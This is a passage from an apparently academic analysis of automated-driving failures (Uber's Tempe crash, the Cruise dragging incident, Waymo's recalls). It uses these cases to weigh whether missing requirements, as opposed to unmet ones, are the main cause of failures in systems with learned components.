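A regulator could also let manufacturers choose their own limits but require them to state these limits in a comparable form. For the pedestrian detector, the manufacturer would describe the ODD in a shared taxonomy and report the miss rate for each condition, along with the number of independent encounters it is based on. The UN guidance only partly supports this approach. Its revised explanation of "sufficient" tests for a system's fallback response no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size, but another revised explanation, on tests with human participants, encourages manufacturers to explain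 how they calculated the number of people. The description of the ODD is on the agenda for the next phase of drafting, and the group's draft mandate sets a deadline of January 2029 for proposals.

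## Driving incidents traced to missing requirements

When developers choose most of the situations that a safety case covers, outsiders may learn what is missing only after a crash or a series of traffic violations. Investigators can then obtain the recorded data and ask how the designers intended the car to behave. They did this most thoroughly after an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

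### Tempe, March 2018

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main account of the crash from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV, and an operator behind the wheel was responsible for taking over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lights. It was inside its ODD, because Uber allowed tests in Tempe at up to 45 mph, on city and rural roads, in any light, and in any weather except heavy rain and snow.

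The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or other, changing several times | along the next lane or standing still |
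| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was usually to follow that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. The woman was walking across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects that stood still or moved along the next lane.

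A program that used the pedestrian's past positions to extend her path into the car's lane could probably have stopped the car in time. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was still 74 metres away, and it needed about 39 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but two rules then prevented it from braking hard. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited for one second, during which it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. If the collision was still unavoidable after that, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

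By a rough calculation, removing these two rules alone would not have helped much. Immediate braking within the limits of 7 m/s² on deceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking force would have built up slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo also came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians, similar to the one in the running example. Uber disabled this system during automated driving because the system's radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, later repeated the encounter on a track with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

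### The missing crossing goal and the distracted operator

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

This was a specification gap, but Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber trained its operators to anticipate them but did not require the software to do so.

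Adding the missing crossing goal for pedestrians would probably not have saved the woman on its own, because the goal does not help if the software classifies the person as a bicycle. The *Vehicle Automation Report* also attributes the wrong classification to the lack of a crosswalk. The final report treats it as a separate weakness, alongside the discarded positions and the missing goal. The system was supposed to identify pedestrians, so the wrong classification was an unmet requirement. The rules on past positions and emergency braking were bad decisions by Uber about what the software should do, rather than missing or unmet requirements.

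Uber later revised the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, allow for people who cross outside crosswalks, and brake hard even if that can only reduce the severity of a collision. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter the inattention that automation encourages. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient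 oversight of testing.

The assumptions E in Jackson's relation included "an attentive operator will take over", and Uber had made this assumption less likely to be true. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked video from the operator-facing camera. Uber relied on the operator as the safeguard for every gap it had not yet found, so blaming the crash only on the missing crossing goal overlooks this safeguard.

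### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi with no operator to take over ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline. Koopman had no outside funding for this work, and he recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

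The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the lane beside it. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

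Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent found three errors that led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The software failed to detect where the woman was, incorrectly recorded a side impact, and got the car's location wrong. The design therefore required an emergency stop after some collisions, but the car did not meet that requirement because of these errors.

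The design also lacked a requirement to establish where the person was before the car moved again after a collision, even though the software had braked on the presumption that the object ahead might be a person. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could have kept it in place if it had waited for them. Instead, it moved, and it stopped only because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which put the system into a restricted mode. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. He recommends that no car move until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone underneath it.

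The software had also missed earlier warning signs. About five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. The robotaxi had accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would leave it in time. Braking immediately when the Nissan threw her back into that lane would have avoided hitting her, but the robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

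Exponent and Koopman differ on how much of this the designers could have anticipated. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Cruise employees described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman points out that the woman might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's path. His example is persuasive because it is ordinary. Engineers can require a car to slow down beside a person stranded in traffic without imagining every way that person might end up in front of it.

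Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. He attributes the end of Cruise's operations mainly to the company's failure to tell regulators promptly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November.

### Waymo's recalls

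Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over how its cars behave in particular situations. A US recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can often correct with a software update.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals on | software, November 2025 |
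| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | restrictions on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | entered closed freeway work zones | software, from June 2026 |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | no freeway trips until new software is ready |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | drove on after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | software, September to November 2026 |

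The manufacturer supplies the description of the defect in a recall report, so these filings give Waymo's own account of what went wrong.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped bus. NHTSA (2025) reports that the car passed close to students getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

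Waymo intended its cars to stay stopped for school buses, but some moved off again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had also designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

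Each of these rules is reasonable on its own, but the software prioritized them wrongly. The car as a whole failed to meet a requirement, because it had to stay stopped and didn't. For the software that chooses between rules, this may be a specification gap, depending on whether anyone had written down that the stop signal takes precedence. The recall report does not include that information. Waymo's cars already had both rules before August and did not behave this way, so tests of the older version would not have caught the problem.

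Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A 24 November email from NHTSA to Waymo mentions a letter in which the Austin school district documented 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses. According to The Robot Report, five of the incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software.

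Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

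The design covered this situation, since the car stopped and requested the relevant information. But a single wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus. Waymo's assumption about the remote worker resembles Uber's about the operator, and requiring a second person to confirm a "No" would have made the system less reliant on that assumption. Correcting the priority between the two rules would not have prevented this failure, because its cause differs from the one in the recall report.

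Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo had reported the update complete.

The update may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the eight school weeks before the update and 40 in the 38 school weeks after it, two-thirds would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. But the cars are required to stay stopped, and Waymo had known about the problem since October 2025, so the later incidents are still failures to meet the requirement even if they became less frequent.

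NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. NHTSA plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones at the start and end of the school day. This will help determine whether the car failed to follow a rule or followed one that was not cautious enough.

### Flooded roads

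On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The defect occurs on higher-speed roads, where the cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

Perception worked, so better training images of floods would not have solved the problem. The software either had no rule to stop for such water on faster roads or had one that did not take effect. The report leaves the cause blank. Its wording suggests that the response differed with the speed of the road, possibly because another driver may hit a car that stops on a fast road. A specification gap or a badly chosen rule is the more likely explanation.

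As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed what the report calls the approved scope of operation. From the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

Restricting the scope was a quick way to reduce the risk, but it does not specify what a car should do if it encounters deep water outside that scope, such as when a burst water main floods a road on a dry day. Similarly, excluding tall people from the tractor's ODD did not specify what the tractor should do if it encountered one.

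### Closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly entered freeway sections closed for construction. The Washington Times (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in the Phoenix area, where the cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. If Waymo's cars were already required to keep out of such zones, failing to recognise one violated that requirement. The wrong priority resembles the conflict between rules in the school bus incidents.

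Waymo began updating its software on 16 June so that cars would detect and avoid closed work zones, according to a copy of NHTSA's recall data, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car enthusiasts' summary of the later filings, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

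In the second week of November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It described the cars as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Three cars had entered restricted work zones in Burlingame, and another had tried to get around a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

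Waymo then stopped its freeway trips across the US. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over hand signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls affected 4,488 driverless vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet.

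The recall for hand signals followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, police officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car's software did not keep the instruction in force once the officer was hidden, which was probably a specification gap. Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

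### What repeated fixes imply

Once a company knows about a situation and requires its cars to handle it, further failures count as unmet requirements. The June update was supposed to keep the cars out of work zones, so the entries at Burlingame were unmet requirements, whatever caused the events in April.

The cause of the police car incident is less clear. A moving police car that holds back traffic is not a work zone, so engineers who tested only the June remedy would have had no reason to include one. The wording of the recalls changed accordingly, from "construction zones" in June to "closed freeway lanes" in November. If the original requirement was too narrow, the police car incident exposed a new gap in the specification while the Burlingame cars were failing to meet that requirement.

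The two problems need different fixes. More images of cones at night might help a car recognise work zones, but they would not make it stay behind a police car. Someone would first have to add that situation to the requirements.

Testing a fix also takes many trials. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle illegally passes no more than one in 1,000 stopped school buses requires about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release its correction for the buses and began installing it on 5 November, after validation described in the recall report as successful. A simulator can produce 3,000 encounters in those six days, but it will not reveal a failure like the one in January if it supplies the remote worker's answers and they are always right.

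### Waymo's crash-rate evidence

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents by pointing to its overall safety record. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (about 92% fewer). It also says neither the school bus defect nor the closed-lane incidents caused a collision, and it told Engadget that the November recalls were standard steps in its approach to safety.

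The figure is Waymo's own, so it is not independent evidence. Checking it requires verifying both Waymo's crash count and the human crash rate used for comparison. US robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which helps verify the count, although Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco crash omitted the dragging. The human rate depends on choices such as which roads, times of day and types of injury to include. The evidence would be stronger if an analyst with no connection to Waymo made these choices.

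Even if the figure is right, it does not show that the cars handle school buses properly. Stopped buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so a car could pass every one and still have an excellent crash rate. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour covered by the 2025 recall, and 12 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of more than one in five per pass.

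Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison is relevant because most of the vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January were not Waymo's. Waymo's cars may already meet the standard of an average driver. The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver is higher, because such a driver would have stayed behind the stop arm.

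### Gaps and unmet requirements by case

Most of the cases involve both a problem in the requirements and a failure to do what they called for:

| Case | Missing or badly chosen rule | Required but not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | no crossing goal away from crosswalks; past positions discarded; no hard braking to reduce severity | recognition of a pedestrian; an attentive operator |
| San Francisco | no check on where the person was before moving; no response to a likely collision in the next lane | an emergency stop after running someone over |
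| School buses, autumn 2025 | possibly no clear priority between two rules | staying stopped |
| School bus, January 2026 | no second check of the remote worker's answer | a correct answer; staying stopped |
| Flooded road | probably no rule to stop on faster roads | not established |
| Work zones, spring 2026 | possibly a wrong priority among hazards | recognition of closed ramps and lanes |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | possibly no rule for police cars that slow traffic | staying out of work zones |
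| Hand signals | no rule to keep obeying an officer who is out of sight | not established |

If the only requirements were "obey traffic law" and "do not hit people", the middle column would be empty. The Waymo entries are less certain than the Tempe entries because they come mainly from the company's short filings and from news reports. For Tempe, the NTSB had access to Uber's recorded data and design.

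Three of the cases share a missing requirement that an ODD would not reveal. Uber's software discarded the woman's past positions, Cruise's lost a woman it had been tracking for more than half a minute, and Waymo's stopped obeying an officer it could no longer detect. An ODD lists the kinds of road user a car may meet, but not how long the software must take account of someone after it can no longer detect them. Engineers could require, for example, that a car not drive through a person's last known position until its sensors show that the space is empty, and test this in a simulator by hiding a pedestrian behind a passing van for two seconds.

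## Whether specification gaps are the main source of failure

One could generalise from the gap these three crashes share and claim that, when a component learns its behaviour from data, most serious failures come from something nobody specified rather than from mistakes in code or training.

### What would settle the question

To test this claim, researchers would need a sample of failures chosen without regard to cause, such as every injury crash in a fleet over a year. They would also need the requirements, the ODD and the annotation guideline as they stood the day before each crash, because companies usually revise them afterwards. Two people would then separately classify every failure, using a definition fixed in advance. If clearly more than half of the failures were specification gaps, the claim would be right. Even a sample of 100 failures might not be decisive, since a finding of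 60 gaps would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Most of the driving incidents had several causes, so the researchers would have to decide how to count such failures. If they count each incident once under every cause, specification gaps and unmet requirements can each be a cause of more than half of the incidents.

The claim also implies a comparison with hand-written software, which has long suffered from missing requirements and false assumptions, as the Warsaw crash showed. If specification gaps cause the same share of failures in hand-written software, learning from data is not the reason for the gaps.

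The nearest available evidence comes from asking engineers what they find difficult and from counting bugs and disengagements.

### What engineers find difficult

For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, for about an hour each, about how they find out, document and test what customers expect. Two worked in research, one in finance and one on data-driven systems for cars.

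One interviewee described a program that looks for errors in a dataset where 10% of the entries are wrong. If the program always answers "no error", it misses every error but is still 90% accurate, so it satisfies a customer who asks only for 90% accuracy. This is a badly chosen requirement rather than a gap, but the example supports the view that specification is a weak point.

The interviewee from the car industry had seen a model that performed well in development but was useless in use. People had entered its training data to satisfy their company's incentive system, so the data did not reflect reality. Vogelsang and Borg conclude that training data need specified and validated requirements, much as code does. The same interviewee doubted that specifying the data would help, because data scientists have to work with whatever data exist.

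*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) studied work closer to the pedestrian detector. It used the same seven group interviews with 19 people as Heyn and colleagues' study of annotation, so the two papers are not independent. The interviewers showed participants a diagram leading from data and annotation to the model and then to the function in the car, and asked how the requirements at each stage relate to each other.

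| Topic | Participants who discussed it |
|---|---|
| Breaking requirements down | 90% |
| Writing specifications | 68% |
| ODDs | 63% |
| Scenarios and edge cases | 58% |
| Traceability | 37% |

Participants could often state the overall goal. One started from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and divided it among the parts of the system. Participants had more trouble specifying the learned component. One could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely labellers had to draw the bounding boxes, because that depends on how the software uses them. Another thought it impossible to capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle in requirements.

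Teams therefore rely on scenarios and ODDs. They start with rough requirements, test the system in simulation or on the road, and refine the requirements as they learn how the car should behave. If a model performs badly in part of the ODD, such as at night or in snow, they select more images taken in those conditions.

With this method, a team expects gaps at the start and uses testing to fill them. The interviews do not show how many gaps remain when the car goes on sale. One participant also said that it is hard to find which module is responsible when a function fails. So even engineers with full access to a system may be unable to classify its failures.

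Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, surveyed people who build systems with learned components in any industry. They received 188 complete responses from 25 countries, mostly from data scientists. Only two respondents called themselves requirements engineers. Out of seven stages of a project, respondents considered understanding the problem and its requirements the most complex. The survey also asked which activities are most difficult when defining requirements, and respondents could choose several:

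| Activity | Share of 171 respondents |
|---|---|
| Managing customer expectations | 67% |
| Aligning requirements with data | 57% |
| Resolving conflicts | 39% |
| Managing changing requirements | 36% |
| Selecting metrics | 34% |
| Eliciting and analysing requirements | 29% |

The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 percentage points either side of these figures. With 171 respondents, the margin should be about seven points. The published intervals seem to measure how precisely the 1,000 resamples were averaged, not how well the respondents represent their profession. Even with the wider margin, the first two activities are clearly ahead of the others.

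About 17% of respondents said that their projects do not document requirements. Such a project has no documented requirements to violate, so a classification based strictly on documentation would count all its failures as specification gaps.

Alves and colleagues also found that the underlying problems, such as unclear goals and customers with little time, are similar to those in conventional software projects. This counts against the idea that learning from data makes specification the weak point.

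The tasks people find hardest may not cause the most failures, because teams may take great care over them and leave easier tasks unchecked. Besides, the interviewers had asked about requirements, so it isn't surprising that people described problems with them.

### Faults in code repositories

For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programming question site Stack Overflow, and found 149 about faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 mentions of faults. The resulting taxonomy has no group for missing requirements. Its five groups cover 92 types of fault in the model, its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors and the use of software libraries.

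The two sources produced very different pictures:

| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Array of numbers with the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong use of a library | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing of data | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |

Mismatched array shapes may produce an error message that a programmer can ask about online, but a team whose training data lacks images of children on rainy nights has no faulty line of code to post. Humbatova and colleagues added the interviews because they recognised this limit of online posts. After an open first question, however, the interviewers asked about training data, model structure, training settings and hardware, which gave people more reason to mention poor data than a missing requirement.

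In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had encountered problems with training data. "Critical" made up 61% of the ratings for these problems, the highest share for any of the 15 categories. This is the study's best evidence on serious faults, but it comes from few people and does not concern driving.

Benchmarks can also leave out data faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) applies the taxonomy to selected faults from the defect4ML collection. Of the 25 entries, seven concern training settings such as the learning rate, and none concerns the quality of the training data. Because the researchers selected the faults, these numbers do not show how common each type is in practice.

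Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They attributed 28% to incorrect algorithms and 27% to incorrect configuration. Many of the bugs had little to do with safety, including 81 that stopped the software from building or installing properly and 49 documentation errors. Only 140 directly affected driving, and the bug reports explicitly identified a safety or security problem in just five cases.

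Garcia and colleagues define a root cause as a mistake that developers make in code, so they record a missing requirement, if at all, as a mistake in the code that someone later changed. Uber's software, for example, had no rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians outside crosswalks. If Apollo's developers had added such a rule to their software, Garcia and colleagues would probably have classified the old code as an incorrect algorithm or a missing condition check.

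*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from the same research group, has more categories but the same difficulty. It classified 1,331 fixes to Apollo and Autoware and attributed about two-thirds to algorithms. In 147 fixes, developers added a condition to handle a special case. Some of these may have addressed specification gaps, but in others a programmer may have forgotten a check that the design already required.

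Category names can also mislead. Chen and colleagues describe one repair as improving "environmental adaptability", which suggests unexpected weather or light. The repair corrected software that cleared the wrong set of signals when messages from the perception system arrived late, which looks like an ordinary coding mistake. Chen and colleagues also included only fixes that changed a single file, which probably excludes many larger additions to a car's behaviour.

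Some researchers count neural-network faults separately. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Interfaces with particular car models accounted for 31% of the bugs and planning and control for 26%, so the neural network can account for at most 43%. Even an exact figure would not show whether a model missed kneeling people because nobody had required it to find them or because it failed to meet such a requirement.

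### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test automated cars in California must report disengagements, when the system gives up control or the test driver takes over. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) uses a language-processing program to analyse the reports from 2014 to 2020. Errors in perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control led to more than 75% of the disengagements, and test drivers initiated more than 80%.

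"Perception error" describes where something went wrong but not why, so the label does not show that poor performance is the main problem. A car that fails to recognise a horse may have broken a requirement to recognise horses, or there may have been no such requirement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a wrongly planned route, which could come from faulty planning software or from inaccurate sensor data. Nobody can identify the underlying cause from the public reports alone, though it might be possible with a company's own logs.

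*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matches reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash records. It attributes none of the 41 disengagements that were followed by crashes to problems with perception, hardware or software. California does not require standard terms for causes, so the researchers had to create their own categories from the companies' descriptions. One cause they recorded was reckless road users, which leaves open whether the automated car should have been ready for such behavior.

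The two results, 75% and none out of 41, differ partly because the studies covered different events, but their categories may also contribute to the difference. Automating the analysis does not solve this problem. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) used a program to group the 2023 reports by their descriptions, then assigned causes to the groups by hand. A program can process thousands of descriptions, but it cannot recover a cause that the company left out of its report.

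### How the definition changes the count

If the dataset is the specification, "not enough training data" and "wrong labels" are specification faults. Classifying them this way would raise the share of specification faults in Humbatova and colleagues' interviews from zero to 12% (26 of 226 mentions). The problems that developers most often rated critical would also become specification faults, although the evidence would be the same.

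Alves and colleagues cite Kästner's suggestion of a still broader definition, in which a trained model can itself be seen as a requirements specification learned from data. This is a useful way to think about checking a model against what people want, but it can't be used to count the causes of failure. Every wrong output would be a specification error, so the claim that specification gaps are the main source of failure would be true by definition.

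Suppose the pedestrian detector misses a man carrying a large box, and the test driver brakes in time. The annotation guideline tells labellers to mark everyone on foot, whatever they are carrying, but nobody in the training images carries a large box. The team adds such images, retrains the detector and finds that it now detects the man. The cause of the original miss depends on who classifies it:

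| Classification | Recorded cause |
|---|---|
| By the written requirements | unmet requirement |
| By the dataset as specification | specification gap |
| By Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy | training fault |
| By the company in its disengagement report | perception error |

All four could agree on every fact. If a sample of 100 failures contained 20 like this one and 35 that no document or image covered, gaps would make up 35% under the first definition and 55% under the second, so the claim that they are the main source of failure would be true only under the second.

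The claim that specification gaps are the main source of failure can be tested only if "specification gap" means something narrower than a fault in the data. The earlier rule was to ask whether anything in the documents or data would have led a tester to check the behaviour beforehand. Here, the words "whatever they are carrying" should have led a tester to check, so the miss is an unmet requirement rather than a specification gap.

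### Requirements written after the accident

Even with a narrow definition, investigators who know what happened can nearly always write a requirement that would have forbidden it, such as "the car must not do this in these circumstances." They can then point out that no earlier document contains that requirement.

This could greatly inflate a count of accidents caused by specification gaps. Suppose 40 of 100 accidents really came from such gaps. If investigators could also name a plausible missing requirement for 80% of the other 60, they would attribute 88 accidents to gaps.

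One check is to ask whether the missing requirement would have prevented the accident. Adding the crossing goal that was missing in Tempe probably would not have prevented that accident. Another check is to give the old documents to engineers who have not heard of the accident, along with a list of 20 situations that includes the real one, and ask which situations the documents cover. If most engineers said the documents covered the real situation, the supposed gap would probably be a product of hindsight.

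It also matters how general the missing requirement is. A rule to keep accounting for people who are out of sight applies to many situations, and engineers could have thought of it without knowing about any particular crash. They were unlikely to have written a rule beforehand for something as specific as another car throwing a woman into the robotaxi's path.

### Why bug counts and accident reports differ

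A bug repository mainly records changes to code, so it contains many coding faults. Accident investigators look for something a company could have done differently, and often find it in the design. Bug repositories and accident reports also cover different stages of a product's life.

Suppose a new driving system has 900 coding faults and 100 specification gaps. Tests based on the requirements find 99% of the coding faults. The team finds only half of the gaps, for instance because a test driver happens to meet the situation:

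| | Coding faults | Specification gaps | Share of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found before release | 891 | 50 | 5% |
| Left in the car | 9 | 50 | 85% |

A researcher who studied the repository would conclude that specification gaps hardly matter, while one who studied the cars on the road would conclude that almost nothing else matters, even though both had counted correctly.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is a good argument for the claim. Tests written to check requirements are a poor way to find what those requirements omit, so specification gaps should be more common among faults that reach the road than among those in a repository.

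The argument is strongest when the other faults are easy to find, such as a coding mistake that causes a failure every time. Testing is much less likely to expose a detector that fails in one encounter out of 1,000, since that detector has a 74% chance of completing 299 encounters without a failure. Detectors with rare performance failures therefore also end up on the road.

### Clear requirements that models do not meet

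The main rival explanation is that engineers knew what they wanted but the model could not do it reliably. Two participants in Habibullah and colleagues' study described customers whose requirements were clear and precise but unachievable. One said customers sometimes ask for a certain accuracy and then send data that makes it impossible to reach.

The same explanation can account for some of the evidence that requirements are difficult. Vogelsang and Borg cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which engineers named requirements as the most difficult activity in developing systems based on machine learning. The reason given was that nobody can estimate or guarantee a model's accuracy in advance. The 57% who told Alves and colleagues that aligning requirements with data is difficult may have had the same problem.

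A detector can fall far short of a clear requirement, such as the limit of one collision in a billion hours. Suppose a car must brake for someone once every ten hours, and its detector misses one such person in 1,000. Without other safeguards, the car would hit someone every 10,000 hours, 100,000 times as often as the requirement allows. A more detailed specification would not close that gap.

Redundant detectors might reduce the number of missed pedestrians. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If their failures were independent, three detectors that each fail once in 1,000 encounters would all miss someone only once in a billion encounters. In practice, their failures are not independent, because a person half hidden by a parked van is hard for all of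 them to detect.

Driving incidents also provide some support for the rival explanation. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses even though the requirement was clear, although at least one case involved a remote worker's mistake.

Defenders of the original claim can reply that an unachievable requirement is itself a bad specification, because the team should have narrowed the ODD or required another sensor. This reply should apply only where the team had evidence of the shortfall before the accident. For example, if tests had shown that the detector could not find people at 5 lux and the team still included that light level in the ODD, the ODD was wrong. If the reply applied to every unmet requirement, no failure could be evidence against the claim.

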